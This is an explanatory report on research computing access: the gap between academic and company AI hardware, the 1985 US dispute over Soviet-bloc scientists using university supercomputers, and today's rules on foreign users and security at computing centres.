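Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academics could train models faster on the hardware they had. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. The team projected from a few measured training steps that four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with default settings, but 18 days with the best combination of known techniques they tested. Some of these techniques free up memory so that each chip can process more data at once. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days on the same four chips.

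Academic equipment has improved since 2020, but more slowly than the largest machines. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers with usable details, median computing capacity rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly what four A100s can do. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, which would amount to almost 100-fold over five years. The conference figures include company papers, which tend to report more hardware, so the typical academic probably has less than the median.

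As companies' machines grew, universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch AI identified no notable model from academia for 2024. Academics still write most of the papers on large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributed 4,851 such papers to universities and 1,425 to companies. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the most expensive stage, and most of the others studied or adapted existing models.

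Public computing is also unevenly spread within the United States. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up 71% of users on national academic machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. R1 universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers, so these shares alone don't show unfair selection. But applying takes staff and time that smaller colleges often lack. The first deadline for Genesis grants came about six weeks after the call opened, which favoured existing teams.

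### A public supercomputer and a company cluster

Colossus 2 has an estimated 100 times the computing capacity of Frontier, where public programmes award most of the time. Pilz and colleagues put Frontier at 14,566 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 using 8-bit rates, but the figure would be about the same at 16 bits, because the H100 and Nvidia's newer chips all run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

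1,475,000 ÷ 14,566 ≈ 101

365 days ÷ 101 ≈ 3.6 days

If both machines ran at their theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could do a year of Frontier's AI work in less than four days. It could do INCITE's 60% share of that work in about two days. The gap is much smaller for 64-bit simulations.

| Resource | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Four A100s, typical for an academic in 2024 | about 1.3 |
| Shared system for Swiss universities | about 10,000 |
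| Frontier | 14,566 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | at least 100,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

For an individual researcher, the difference between the first row and the second or third matters more than the difference from the last. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 2.7 years on four A100s at 40% of their peak. A group with 7,300 node-hours on Isambard-AI could finish it in under a week. Public provision therefore narrows the gap for medium-sized projects if the researcher can get an award, but it doesn't let universities train models as large as those of the leading companies.

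### Would more public computing produce better or safer research?

Papers that use more computing tend to be cited more. Hao and colleagues studied 5,889 accepted papers from eight conferences and found that institutions with more processing power tended to produce more-cited work, though the number of GPUs mattered less. They acknowledge that reputation and other resources probably explain part of this, since a famous laboratory attracts both money and readers. The data are also poor, as only about 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs. When the team could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of authors had used more than they reported.

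The benefit looks small in Chen and colleagues' larger sample. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing had 84–90% of the reported capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times as much computing was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic that year. However, the study covers only published papers, so it leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because they had no chips. It also measures the size of the hardware, not how long anyone used it.

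Citations may also miss some of the most useful work. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training method, but later experiments showed that the method mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments suit universities, but they require training several large models that differ in one respect, which is hard to do on four GPUs.

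The argument that public computing would help make AI safer is similar but has less evidence behind it. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that the computing divide reduces independent scrutiny of influential models. More chips would help outside researchers train models with known flaws and test ways of detecting them, but researchers who need to examine the inside of a company's unreleased model would still need the company to grant access. None of these studies measures whether extra public computing made any AI system safer.

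Several surveys and usage records suggest that computing often isn't the main constraint. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found more concern about talent and data than about computing, with little difference between universities and companies. But results vary with the question asked. In a 2023 survey of over 400 researchers by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Gelles and colleagues worked, more than three-quarters cited insufficient computing power when asked why they had revised projects, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That survey came before most of the recent growth in company data centres, so the main constraint may have changed.

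Support staff may matter more than machines to how much a university publishes. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) compared spending and output at five R1 universities. Salaries for research computing staff explained 39% of the variation in publications, and the universities' own computing capacity explained 15%. Each extra $100,000 of salaries was associated with 135 more publications a year, which is far too many for one employee to have caused. Growing universities probably hire more staff and also publish more for other reasons.

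Some shared machines also appear to sit idle while researchers elsewhere complain of shortages. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a network of over 1,400 GPUs at American institutions whose average utilisation was 21%. It rose to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for A100s. Better scheduling produced almost 50% more use of the same hardware, at a small fraction of the cost of new chips.

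Still, a shortage of computing can cause a shortage of skilled people. In interviews for *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), students without GPUs described learning AI as formulas they could never try out. A junior developer who had graduated with no practical GPU experience missed a deadline at work. In a place like that, even a small public cluster might do more good than the same chips would at a rich university.

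A computing centre could test the benefits of an award more directly by holding a lottery among proposals near the cut-off and comparing the winners' work with the losers' a few years later. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so reputation couldn't explain the result.

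## Why did the US government try to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off university supercomputers?

In 1985, as NSF was setting up its four university supercomputer centres, the Reagan administration tried to bar Soviet-bloc citizens from using them. It didn't want these researchers using machines that American companies couldn't sell to Moscow. Officials also had a second reason, which they kept secret at the time. They had persuaded Japan to help keep the same people off supercomputers around the world, but the United States had no such rule at home.

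### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

Western governments founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They used it to coordinate export controls against communist countries, including China, which officials called "proscribed". Lewis (1984) reported in *Allies Curb Computers for Soviet* that in July 1984, after two and a half years of talks, the United States, 13 NATO allies and Japan widened the embargo from large computers to smaller ones with military uses.

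The Soviet Union was far behind in supercomputing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* predicted that it would not have a supercomputer until 1985 at the earliest, nine years after the first American commercial one. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* defined a supercomputer as any machine that could do more than 100 million operations a second. One of Frontier's accelerators has a peak rate 478,000 times that. But according to *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, a 1985 New York Times report, supercomputers of the time could solve in a day problems that took the largest conventional computers months or years.

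An embargo on sales doesn't stop anyone from travelling to a machine and using it there. The administration's Senior Interagency Group on technology transfer discussed this problem on March 16, 1984. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), since declassified, records a decision to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Officials thought refusing to sell the machines was futile if Soviet scientists could run military programs on one in a third country. Japan agreed that both countries would require foreign buyers to keep nationals of CoCom-proscribed countries off the machines. West Germany also joined the arrangement.

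A foreign buyer of a Cray therefore had to turn away a Polish physicist, yet an Eastern European scientist was using a Cray at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado to study comets. When asked why the United States had no such rule at home, American negotiators said they were reviewing the matter and planned to act soon. By August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to protect its supercomputers, according to William Schneider, the State Department under secretary who chaired the interagency group. Schneider wanted an American system with the same purpose.

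### What officials considered in August 1985

A working group under Schneider counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's. Of the 65 in the United States, private companies had 30, government sites 29 and universities six. The NSF centres would add to the university total.

Scientists from proscribed countries had already used American supercomputers for "hundreds of hours", because no policy prevented it. Some officials thought that was more than enough for significant military or intelligence work. Five hundred hours, for example, is about three weeks of continuous use, which would equal almost two years on a conventional computer if each day replaced at least a month. The working group was most concerned about nuclear weapons design, anti-submarine warfare and research related to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme.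 But it gave no example of a visitor who had done such work, and it thought visitors were unlikely to run military programs if they believed someone was monitoring them.

The group set out three options for university and private machines:

| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| No access, enforced through visas | It would match Japan's policy and the terms of US exports, give the most protection and affect few people. The government would enforce it, not the universities. | It would end some harmless joint research, might provoke restrictions on American scientists abroad, and would mean more work for the FBI and immigration service. Some spies might still get through. |
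| No access, with exceptions approved by the government | Universities could host some of the scientists they wanted. | Officials would have to review each case, centres would still have enforcement work, and the exceptions would weaken the agreement with other countries. |
| Indirect access, with monitoring | Basic science could continue, centres would know more about what visitors' programs did, and academics might accept it. | It would be complicated, carry a higher risk of misuse and leave hard decisions to centre managers. The United States couldn't keep demanding a full ban from foreign buyers. |

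Senior officials met on August 12 to discuss them. Nearly every agency wanted a strict ban on access to government-owned machines. The exceptions were the Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which said nobody had briefed them on the threat and the facts were not well developed. They asked the other agencies to wait until after their visit to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, later that month.

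The Energy Department's hesitation deserves some weight because the department ran the laboratories that designed American warheads and knew what supercomputers contributed to that work. It had also helped negotiate the agreement with Japan. But its officials were asking for evidence and had not concluded that the threat was small.

At the meeting, the group decided to treat the NSF centres like private machines and to send a team to consult universities. The team would present "no access" as the starting position, and the group would revisit the question in September.

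### The clause in the contracts

NSF had already tried to impose its own ban. The contracts it offered the four centres barred citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from using their machines, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. The universities would have had to enforce the rule themselves. Allen Sinisgalli, who negotiated for the group of universities behind the Princeton centre, said the clause surprised them. He objected that the government had never before tried to control a facility with no classified work.

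Cornell, Princeton and Illinois all refused to accept the government's restrictions on Soviet-bloc scientists. Stanford had taken a similar position in 1982, when it cancelled a visit by Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, because the State Department expected the university to enforce limits on what he could see. Stanford argued that once the government had let a visitor into the country, it couldn't expect the university to follow him around (Sanger 1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*).

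NSF then offered a softer clause, under which each centre would follow whatever national policy the government adopted. San Diego and the Princeton centre accepted this, though Princeton kept the option of withdrawing if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected even to the new wording, and NSF dropped it for them. In December, however, Physics Today reported that every contract contained a reminder to follow national policy, so it isn't clear how much the two universities had gained. NSF's general counsel, Charles Herz, said the agency would have to enforce any policy that the president signed. A university would then have to comply, leave the programme or pay for its own supercomputer.

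On November 3 the American Physical Society (APS) became the first professional society to oppose the plan. Its council accepted that the government could classify information essential to defence, but called restrictions on unclassified university facilities an "unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom" and argued that they would eventually threaten America's technological lead. Many academics also worried that more restrictions would follow, even though Reagan had just signed a directive, NSDD-189, that generally left unclassified fundamental research unrestricted. Robert Park, who ran the society's public affairs office, pointed out in Physics Today's *Supercomputer access* (1986) that campuses had hundreds of other instruments that Americans couldn't export to proscribed countries. If the export ban justified keeping foreign scientists off a supercomputer, it could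 justify keeping them away from these instruments too.

Some physicists disagreed with the society. Howard Greyber, an APS member who worked at the Defense Department, replied that universities took public money and paid no property tax, so they owed something to the elected government. He wanted the society's members to vote on the matter. He also thought that leading Soviet scientists were proposing joint projects, including one on nuclear fusion, to get access to American supercomputers, but he offered no evidence about their motives.

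### The Pentagon's argument and NSF's alternative

Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's efforts to control exports of strategic technology, argued for a ban. He said that if the United States refused to sell the machines but let Soviet scientists use them on American soil, "you have lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop." He said that visitors from Warsaw Pact countries were often suspected or known intelligence agents. He conceded that some were real researchers, but seriously doubted that the government could manage a system of exceptions.

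His colleague Donald Goldstein gave a more specific example. Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model nuclear winter, the atmospheric disaster that many researchers expected to follow a nuclear war. Goldstein saw an obvious overlap between that work and calculating the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target.

The administration was also trying to improve scientific contacts with Moscow. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev revived an exchange agreement that had lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that the two countries had not benefited equally from earlier exchanges. This argument would apply to any laboratory a Soviet visitor entered, with or without a supercomputer.

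Erich Bloch, NSF's director, tried to prevent a ban. In a letter to Schneider on September 27, he listed safeguards that the centres had agreed to adopt. Staff would keep the machines in locked rooms and watch them around the clock. Users would need an identification number and password, and couldn't open anyone else's files without permission. User manuals would be freely available on site, but only the manufacturers' contractors would hold the maintenance manuals.

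Bloch considered break-ins a small threat and was more concerned about authorized users who abused their access. Most computer time would go to research that had passed peer review, so a user would need a credible project and a scientific reputation. The centres would record each user's time to the millisecond and report it to the project's leader and to NSF. Intelligence agencies could see the lists of users. Soviet-bloc students could have small amounts of time for coursework under faculty supervision.

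This was still surveillance, but it applied to all users and didn't bar anyone. John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, also tried to find out how many scientists a ban would affect. He had the State Department's computers check the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects. The check found two who would be affected, both Czech citizens. Connolly called it at most a 1% problem and thought it made no sense to risk a valuable programme over so few people.

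### What could a visitor have learned or computed?

A visitor at a terminal would have learned little about how to build a supercomputer. Users see the software and the results, and Bloch's plan kept the maintenance manuals away even from the centres' regular staff. Administration officials told Sanger that they weren't worried about Soviet scholars stealing the technology itself. (Other officials did worry about it, and the interagency group listed it among the reasons for controls.)

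Programming skill was a more realistic concern. American intelligence officials thought that Soviet visitors could learn to write better scientific and military software. Passwords and usage reports would not have prevented this, because visitors would have learned by doing the work that reviewers had approved. Those skills would also have been useful at home once the Soviet Union had faster machines. In April 1987 Gorbachev called supercomputers a "top priority task for our science and economy", according to Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott in *Scientific Computing In The Soviet Union*. A ban would have limited this learning more effectively than monitoring, though Soviet scientists could still have read American papers and talked to American programmers.

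The third possibility was that a visitor would secretly run a military calculation. To simulate a warhead, the visitor would have had to put a weapons program and its data on an American computer, where the staff might copy them. Academics doubted that Soviet scientists would reveal so much about important projects, or that they could get enough computer time for serious work. The interagency working group largely agreed with the first point, as long as somebody was monitoring the machine.

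It is less certain how much the monitoring would have caught. Bloch's reports would probably have exposed a large diversion of time, such as a project using 50 hours more than expected, but missed a small one, because they recorded computing time and not what a program was for. A visitor with a legitimate study of airflow might have added a few runs on the shape of a missile, using much the same equations. A specialist would have had to read the program and its input data to notice. The interagency group's third option included that kind of screening, which is partly why officials expected the option to burden the centres. Bloch's safeguards would not have prevented a nuclear winter study, which a Soviet scientist could have proposed openly.

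Connolly's figure of two in 700 probably understates the number of people affected, since it covers only project leaders, and students and visiting scholars from the Soviet bloc usually worked on someone else's project. But the interagency group also expected the number to be small, and saw that as a reason for a ban because few people would suffer. A ban could still have been justified, since one well-placed spy could do a lot of damage, but the small number weakens Bryen's objection to exceptions. If only a few dozen people a year needed a decision, officials could have examined each case carefully.

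### Campus machines and commercial ones

A Soviet-bloc scientist shut out of Princeton could have tried to buy supercomputer time from a company. Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at NSF, named Boeing and United Computing as possible sellers and said any policy would have to close this loophole. The interagency group counted two private machines available to any paying customer. Digital Productions, a Hollywood company, also rented out its Cray when it wasn't making graphics for films and television commercials.

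NSF's original clause would therefore have provided little security on its own. It covered only the new centres, where users would already have to pass peer review, and did not cover companies that might know nothing about their customers' research. Pamela Smith, an aide to Schneider, agreed that controlling campus machines but not commercial ones made no sense.

The administration's wider plan was more coherent, because a restriction on a scientist's visa would apply at every computer in the country and the export conditions would cover new machines sold abroad. But the plan would be hard to enforce. The interagency group expected the most trouble with commercial services, because these knew less about their customers than universities did. Bryen admitted that the government would struggle to monitor everyone with a restricted visa, though he added that the FBI already followed them around.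 A visa rule also couldn't stop anyone who connected from abroad.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* proposed a simpler solution. If the government believed that a scholar was dangerous, it should refuse the visa. That would leave the decision with the agencies that had the intelligence and spare universities from policing their guests. The best argument for a blanket ban on supercomputer use is that visa refusals would not stop a spy whom nobody suspected. But such a spy could do plenty of harm on an American campus without a supercomputer, so this is really an argument against the exchanges themselves.

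### How the dispute ended

The same editorial, published on February 12, 1986, said the government had "apparently won" and would place stringent restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars, but it still urged the universities not to agree to the rules.

Not everyone at the Pentagon supported a total ban, either. By May, Donald Hicks, its head of research and engineering, had publicly questioned the need for one, according to Park's letter in Physics Today. Park noted that Hicks was not known for being soft on academic scientists.

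There is no good evidence that Reagan ever signed a directive on access to supercomputers, or that the centres applied a common rule to Soviet-bloc users. The question was still causing difficulty in February 1989, when researchers were hoping for a network that would connect thousands of them to America's largest computers. In the Los Angeles Times article *Open Exchange of Information vs. Security Concerns*, Michael Michaud, who ran the State Department's office of advanced technology, was asked whether the network would include Soviet researchers. "We need to look at the implications," he replied. His answer suggests that no firm ban was in force, although he may have been considering whether to relax one as relations with Moscow improved.

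## What rules apply to foreign users and to security at computing centres today?

The United States has no single rule on which foreigners may use a supercomputer. A Chinese student at an American university can get time on an NSF machine much as an American student can. Before she can use a machine at an Energy Department science laboratory, the department has to ask other US agencies what they know about her. The three nuclear weapons laboratories can admit her only if an official certifies to Congress that admitting her would serve national security.

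### Fundamental research

Reagan signed NSDD-189 on September 21, 1985, during the dispute over Soviet-bloc scientists. The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development and work that its owners keep private for commercial or security reasons.

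Under the directive, an agency that thinks federally funded fundamental research is dangerous should classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. If the agency doesn't classify the work, it can't restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This exception is large because Congress can restrict research by law and export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published at the time in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned academics that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

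The Export Administration Regulations similarly exclude technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. But a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* limits this exclusion to what comes out of the research. If a chip company lends a university team confidential design documents to help speed up a climate model, the team can publish the model and its results, but the documents remain controlled.

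A university can also lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions. Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory in California, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no limits on publication and no citizenship rules for the research team. A university that agreed to keep Chinese students off a project might therefore make the results subject to export controls.

### Running a job and receiving technology

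A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) defines that country as the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the translated version that a processor runs. According to the Bureau, a university needs a licence to give a foreign national controlled technology if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country.

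A foreign user who runs a job on a controlled machine usually receives no controlled technology because, as in 1985, users learn very little about how to build the machine. But an engineer who gave her the manufacturing instructions for an accelerator would need a licence, even though no hardware had moved, because she could take that knowledge home.

Berkeley Lab warns that letting a foreign national use controlled equipment can sometimes transfer technology too. A technician who installs, maintains and repairs a supercomputer learns much more about it than someone who submits jobs from a laptop. A centre can also make a deemed export by giving a foreign user the source code of a controlled program, whichever computer runs it.

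The deemed-export rule does little about the other worry of 1985, that a visitor would run military calculations, so the computing centres' own rules have to deal with it. (Companies that rent out chips are subject to different rules, which changed in November 2026.)

### One student and two machines

Suppose a Chinese citizen doing a doctorate at an American university wants to simulate battery materials. She applies for time first on an NSF machine and then on Frontier.

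| Stage | NSF machine, through ACCESS | Frontier, at Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Project | ACCESS staff check that she can lead a small project under her adviser's guidance. | A programme such as INCITE awards the time, and the laboratory's export control staff check the project for sensitive data. |
| Institution | She needs a university email address and no association with certain listed organisations. | Her university signs a user agreement with the laboratory's operator. |
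| Personal checks | NSF reviews the affiliations of international users every six months. | The Energy Department asks other US agencies whether they hold information about her. |
| Final approval | The machine's operator accepts or refuses her exchange of credits. | The project leader approves her account, and an authorised US citizen approves her access. |

ACCESS wouldn't exclude her for her nationality, but it might for her connections. ACCESS (2025) announced in October that users must not be associated with anything that appears on any of five US government lists. These include the Entity List, the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism and two Defense Department lists. China isn't a listed sponsor of terrorism, but several of its universities with military ties are on the Entity List. A current post at one of them would exclude her. The notice doesn't define "associated",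 so it's unclear whether an old bachelor's degree from one would too. Operators can also add their own restrictions on international collaborators.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, tells foreign users to allow 15–35 days for approval. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility asks foreign users for a passport number, immigration papers and a CV.

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order of March 31, sets the underlying rules. It covers remote access to the department's technology, so the checks apply even if the student stays on her own campus. China is one of the department's "countries of risk", so she has to fill in an additional questionnaire, and the search for information about her must finish before she starts. The order recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. If she is approved, her access lasts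 up to two years, or until her immigration status expires.

A foreign scientist's research topic matters less if she is a visiting user than if she works for the laboratory. The Department of Energy keeps a "risk matrix" of sensitive research that neither classification nor export controls protect. Someone from a country of risk who wants to join restricted work normally needs approval from an under secretary, one of the department's most senior officials. But the department's order exempts researchers who use facilities such as Frontier under a user agreement. A Chinese scientist on Oak Ridge's staff might therefore need an under secretary's approval for work that a visiting Chinese user could do without it.

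### Tighter rules at the national laboratories

Until late 2025, the department completed many of its checks after a foreigner had started work. Now most people with ties to a country on its "sensitive" list must wait for approval before starting. Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its users in December that vetting would take longer for people from Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Staff from countries of risk can also no longer host visitors from any country on the sensitive list.

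Berkeley Lab advises hosts to allow 60 days for reviews and reports that they are taking almost that long. It can't speed them up. Each visit needs a new request, and approval at one laboratory doesn't count at another. New employees from sensitive countries, even remote ones, also can't start until the reviews finish.

The department defines nationality much more broadly than export law does. It counts people as nationals of a country of risk if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for or represent an organisation based there. For example, the deemed-export rule treats a British citizen born in Shanghai as British, but Oak Ridge treats them as Chinese. The department also counts US permanent residents as foreign, but not naturalised American citizens.

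Congress has set stricter rules for the nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). Under a law of December 2024, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may enter only their public areas. The Energy Secretary or the head of the nuclear security agency can waive the ban case by case, with a written certification to Congress.

Some politicians want similar limits at all 17 national laboratories. In a letter of June 23, Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton cited the department's figures for Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026). There were about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 longer assignments and 2,100 employees, and Chinese nationals used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators called this "systemic exposure", but their letter gives no example of theft. User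 facilities include X-ray sources and microscopes as well as supercomputers, and the figure of 5,000 is for uses rather than people.

The proposed GATE Act would require the Energy Department and the FBI to clear visitors from five countries before they enter any laboratory, according to the Washington Free Beacon. Officials would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. MeriTalk reported that Tom Cotton and 11 other Republican senators asked the department in January to keep Chinese nationals away from its AI and energy work under the Genesis Mission.

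### Europe and Britain

EuroHPC decides eligibility mainly by where people live and work. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Bologna can join a project there on the same terms as an Italian student, though the centre that runs the machine may make its own checks. In May 2024, EU governments adopted a recommendation on research security that favours assessing the risks of each collaboration over singling out countries.

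Britain's public programmes also generally expect a project's leader to work at a British institution. Nationality matters more when researchers apply for visas. Foreign postgraduates and researchers in certain sensitive subjects first need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office runs. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other allies are exempt, but Chinese citizens aren't. This resembles the visa policy that the Los Angeles Times proposed in 1986. But the scheme is based on the subject of study, so it won't stop a chemist from getting a certificate for harmless work and later running something else.

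### Accounts, zones and logs

Checks on people are only part of a centre's security, because an intruder can steal the account of someone who has passed them all. Special Publication 800-223, guidance for supercomputers published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a system into four zones. Users log in and move files through the access zone, their jobs run in the computing zone, files are kept in the storage zone, and administrators control the system from the management zone. An intruder who gets into the access zone should still face barriers before reaching the others.

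Supercomputers need their own security guidance because ordinary tools can slow them down. A program that inspects every file a node opens takes time from the simulation and may make other nodes wait. Centres therefore rely heavily on protecting the boundaries between zones. In January 2025, NIST followed the guide with a draft "overlay", Special Publication 800-234. It starts from the agency's general catalogue of security measures and adapts 60 of them to supercomputers.

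Oak Ridge runs two environments, "open" and "moderate", and Frontier is in the moderate one. According to a guide for users of LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, the two have separate networks, file systems and login nodes. Users of the open side log in with a password, but Frontier also requires a one-time code from a token or phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

Operators also monitor users after they log in. Under a 2020 version of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guides*, users accept that authorised staff and investigators can examine their information without notice while the users have access and for three years afterwards. Accounts stop working after six months without use. This removes an easy way in for intruders, since the owner of a forgotten account is unlikely to notice someone else using it.

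Some data must be kept in a separate enclave with its own list of users. Wichita State University's *Export Compliance Computing* describes servers for export-controlled work, which people can use only after a further approval process that starts with their department head. Because this work is kept separate, the university can leave its main cluster open to foreign students.

### The shutdowns of May 2020

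On May 11, 2020, the operators of ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed it to users after discovering an intrusion. Within days, German centres, including those in Jülich, Stuttgart and Munich, also took machines offline, and the Swiss national centre cut off outside access. ARCHER's users couldn't log in for more than a week, and all of them needed new passwords and keys. The shutdowns came during the first wave of Covid-19, when many centres had given priority to research on the virus.

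A European academic security team reported that intruders moved between centres with stolen login details and used some machines to mine cryptocurrency. The main documented damage was lost computing time and a lot of work for staff. Investigators published no evidence that the intruders had stolen research on a large scale.

Stricter nationality rules would have made little difference, because the intruders used legitimate researchers' accounts. One-time codes would probably have helped more. The intrusions also showed how scientific collaboration can weaken security. Many researchers have accounts at several centres, so an intruder can use one stolen account to reach others.

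### What harm has open access done?

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked NSF to cut off every Chinese institution from ACCESS. In his letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he claimed that Chinese military universities, including the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had "obtained approved access and login credentials". He also pointed out that one ACCESS machine, at Texas A&M University, has H100 chips, which need a licence for export to China.

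The evidence was a list on the ACCESS login page. The list belongs to a service that lets people sign in with their home university's password, so it shows which universities' passwords the service recognises, not whether anyone at those universities had an ACCESS account or computing time. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) searched the same page for "China" and found dozens of universities. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, treated the list as verification that NUDT had access, but the list doesn't establish that.

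Still, Moolenaar had found a real weakness. The House Select Committee on China reported in May 2026, in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, that NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts. Project leaders now have to certify that their collaborators have no ties to restricted organisations. The committee didn't publish how many users were involved, where they came from or what they had run, so the case shows that screening was poor but not that anyone did military work.

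There is better evidence that Chinese military institutions want American computing technology. In 2025 the software company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip design tools to front companies for China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). These were commercial sales, so stricter login requirements at ACCESS wouldn't have prevented them.

Other allegations concern joint research. FDD cites an estimate by the Center for Research Security and Integrity that nearly $1 billion of federal money went to research involving Chinese defence-linked organisations from 2019 to 2025. The House Select Committee on China has listed individual papers, including one that Texas A&M researchers wrote with a Beijing computing centre under China's main nuclear weapons organisation. These collaborations are hard to defend politically, but the dollar figure measures the size of the projects, not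 what China gained from them. Since anyone can read a published paper, the Chinese partner's extra benefit would be the skills and unpublished methods its scientists picked up, which are much harder to measure.

In a 2022 report on Los Alamos, the intelligence company Strider Technologies identified 162 scientists who had worked at the laboratory between 1987 and 2021 and then returned to China for research jobs, some of them on military technology. Only 15 had been permanent staff. China probably benefited from their experience, but most people who change jobs take their skills with them, and the report doesn't show that all 162 had taken secrets.

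NSF has responded with a wider policy on research with listed organisations. In *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the University of Kentucky told researchers to expect it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. By then, NSF had begun to apply some of the restrictions, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*.

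### What have the restrictions cost?

The best evidence on the harm done by security measures concerns research in general, especially after 2018, when the Justice Department started its China Initiative against economic espionage. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who think about leaving don't always leave. But the team also tracked scientists' moves using the addresses on their published papers, and found that more were returning to China. Better salaries and laboratories there probably explain some of the increase.

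In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with similar scientists who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. After that, the scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to the others, particularly in the citations their work received. Both groups experienced the same funding changes and pandemic, so the political tension is a plausible cause.

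Neither study isolates the effect of rules on supercomputers. A 60-day wait for an account is a much smaller burden than a criminal investigation, and a student who needs only a small machine can use ACCESS without that wait. The wait is harder on a laboratory trying to hire someone with other offers. Because the department's definition includes birthplace, the wait also affects people born in China who no longer have any connection to the country.

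### Should governments classify less and open the rest?

Many scientists would prefer strong protection for a few subjects and none for the others. NSDD-189 was already based on this idea and drew on a 1982 study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study concluded that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the question for NSF and urged the government to keep to NSDD-189 and not to create new categories of partly restricted research.

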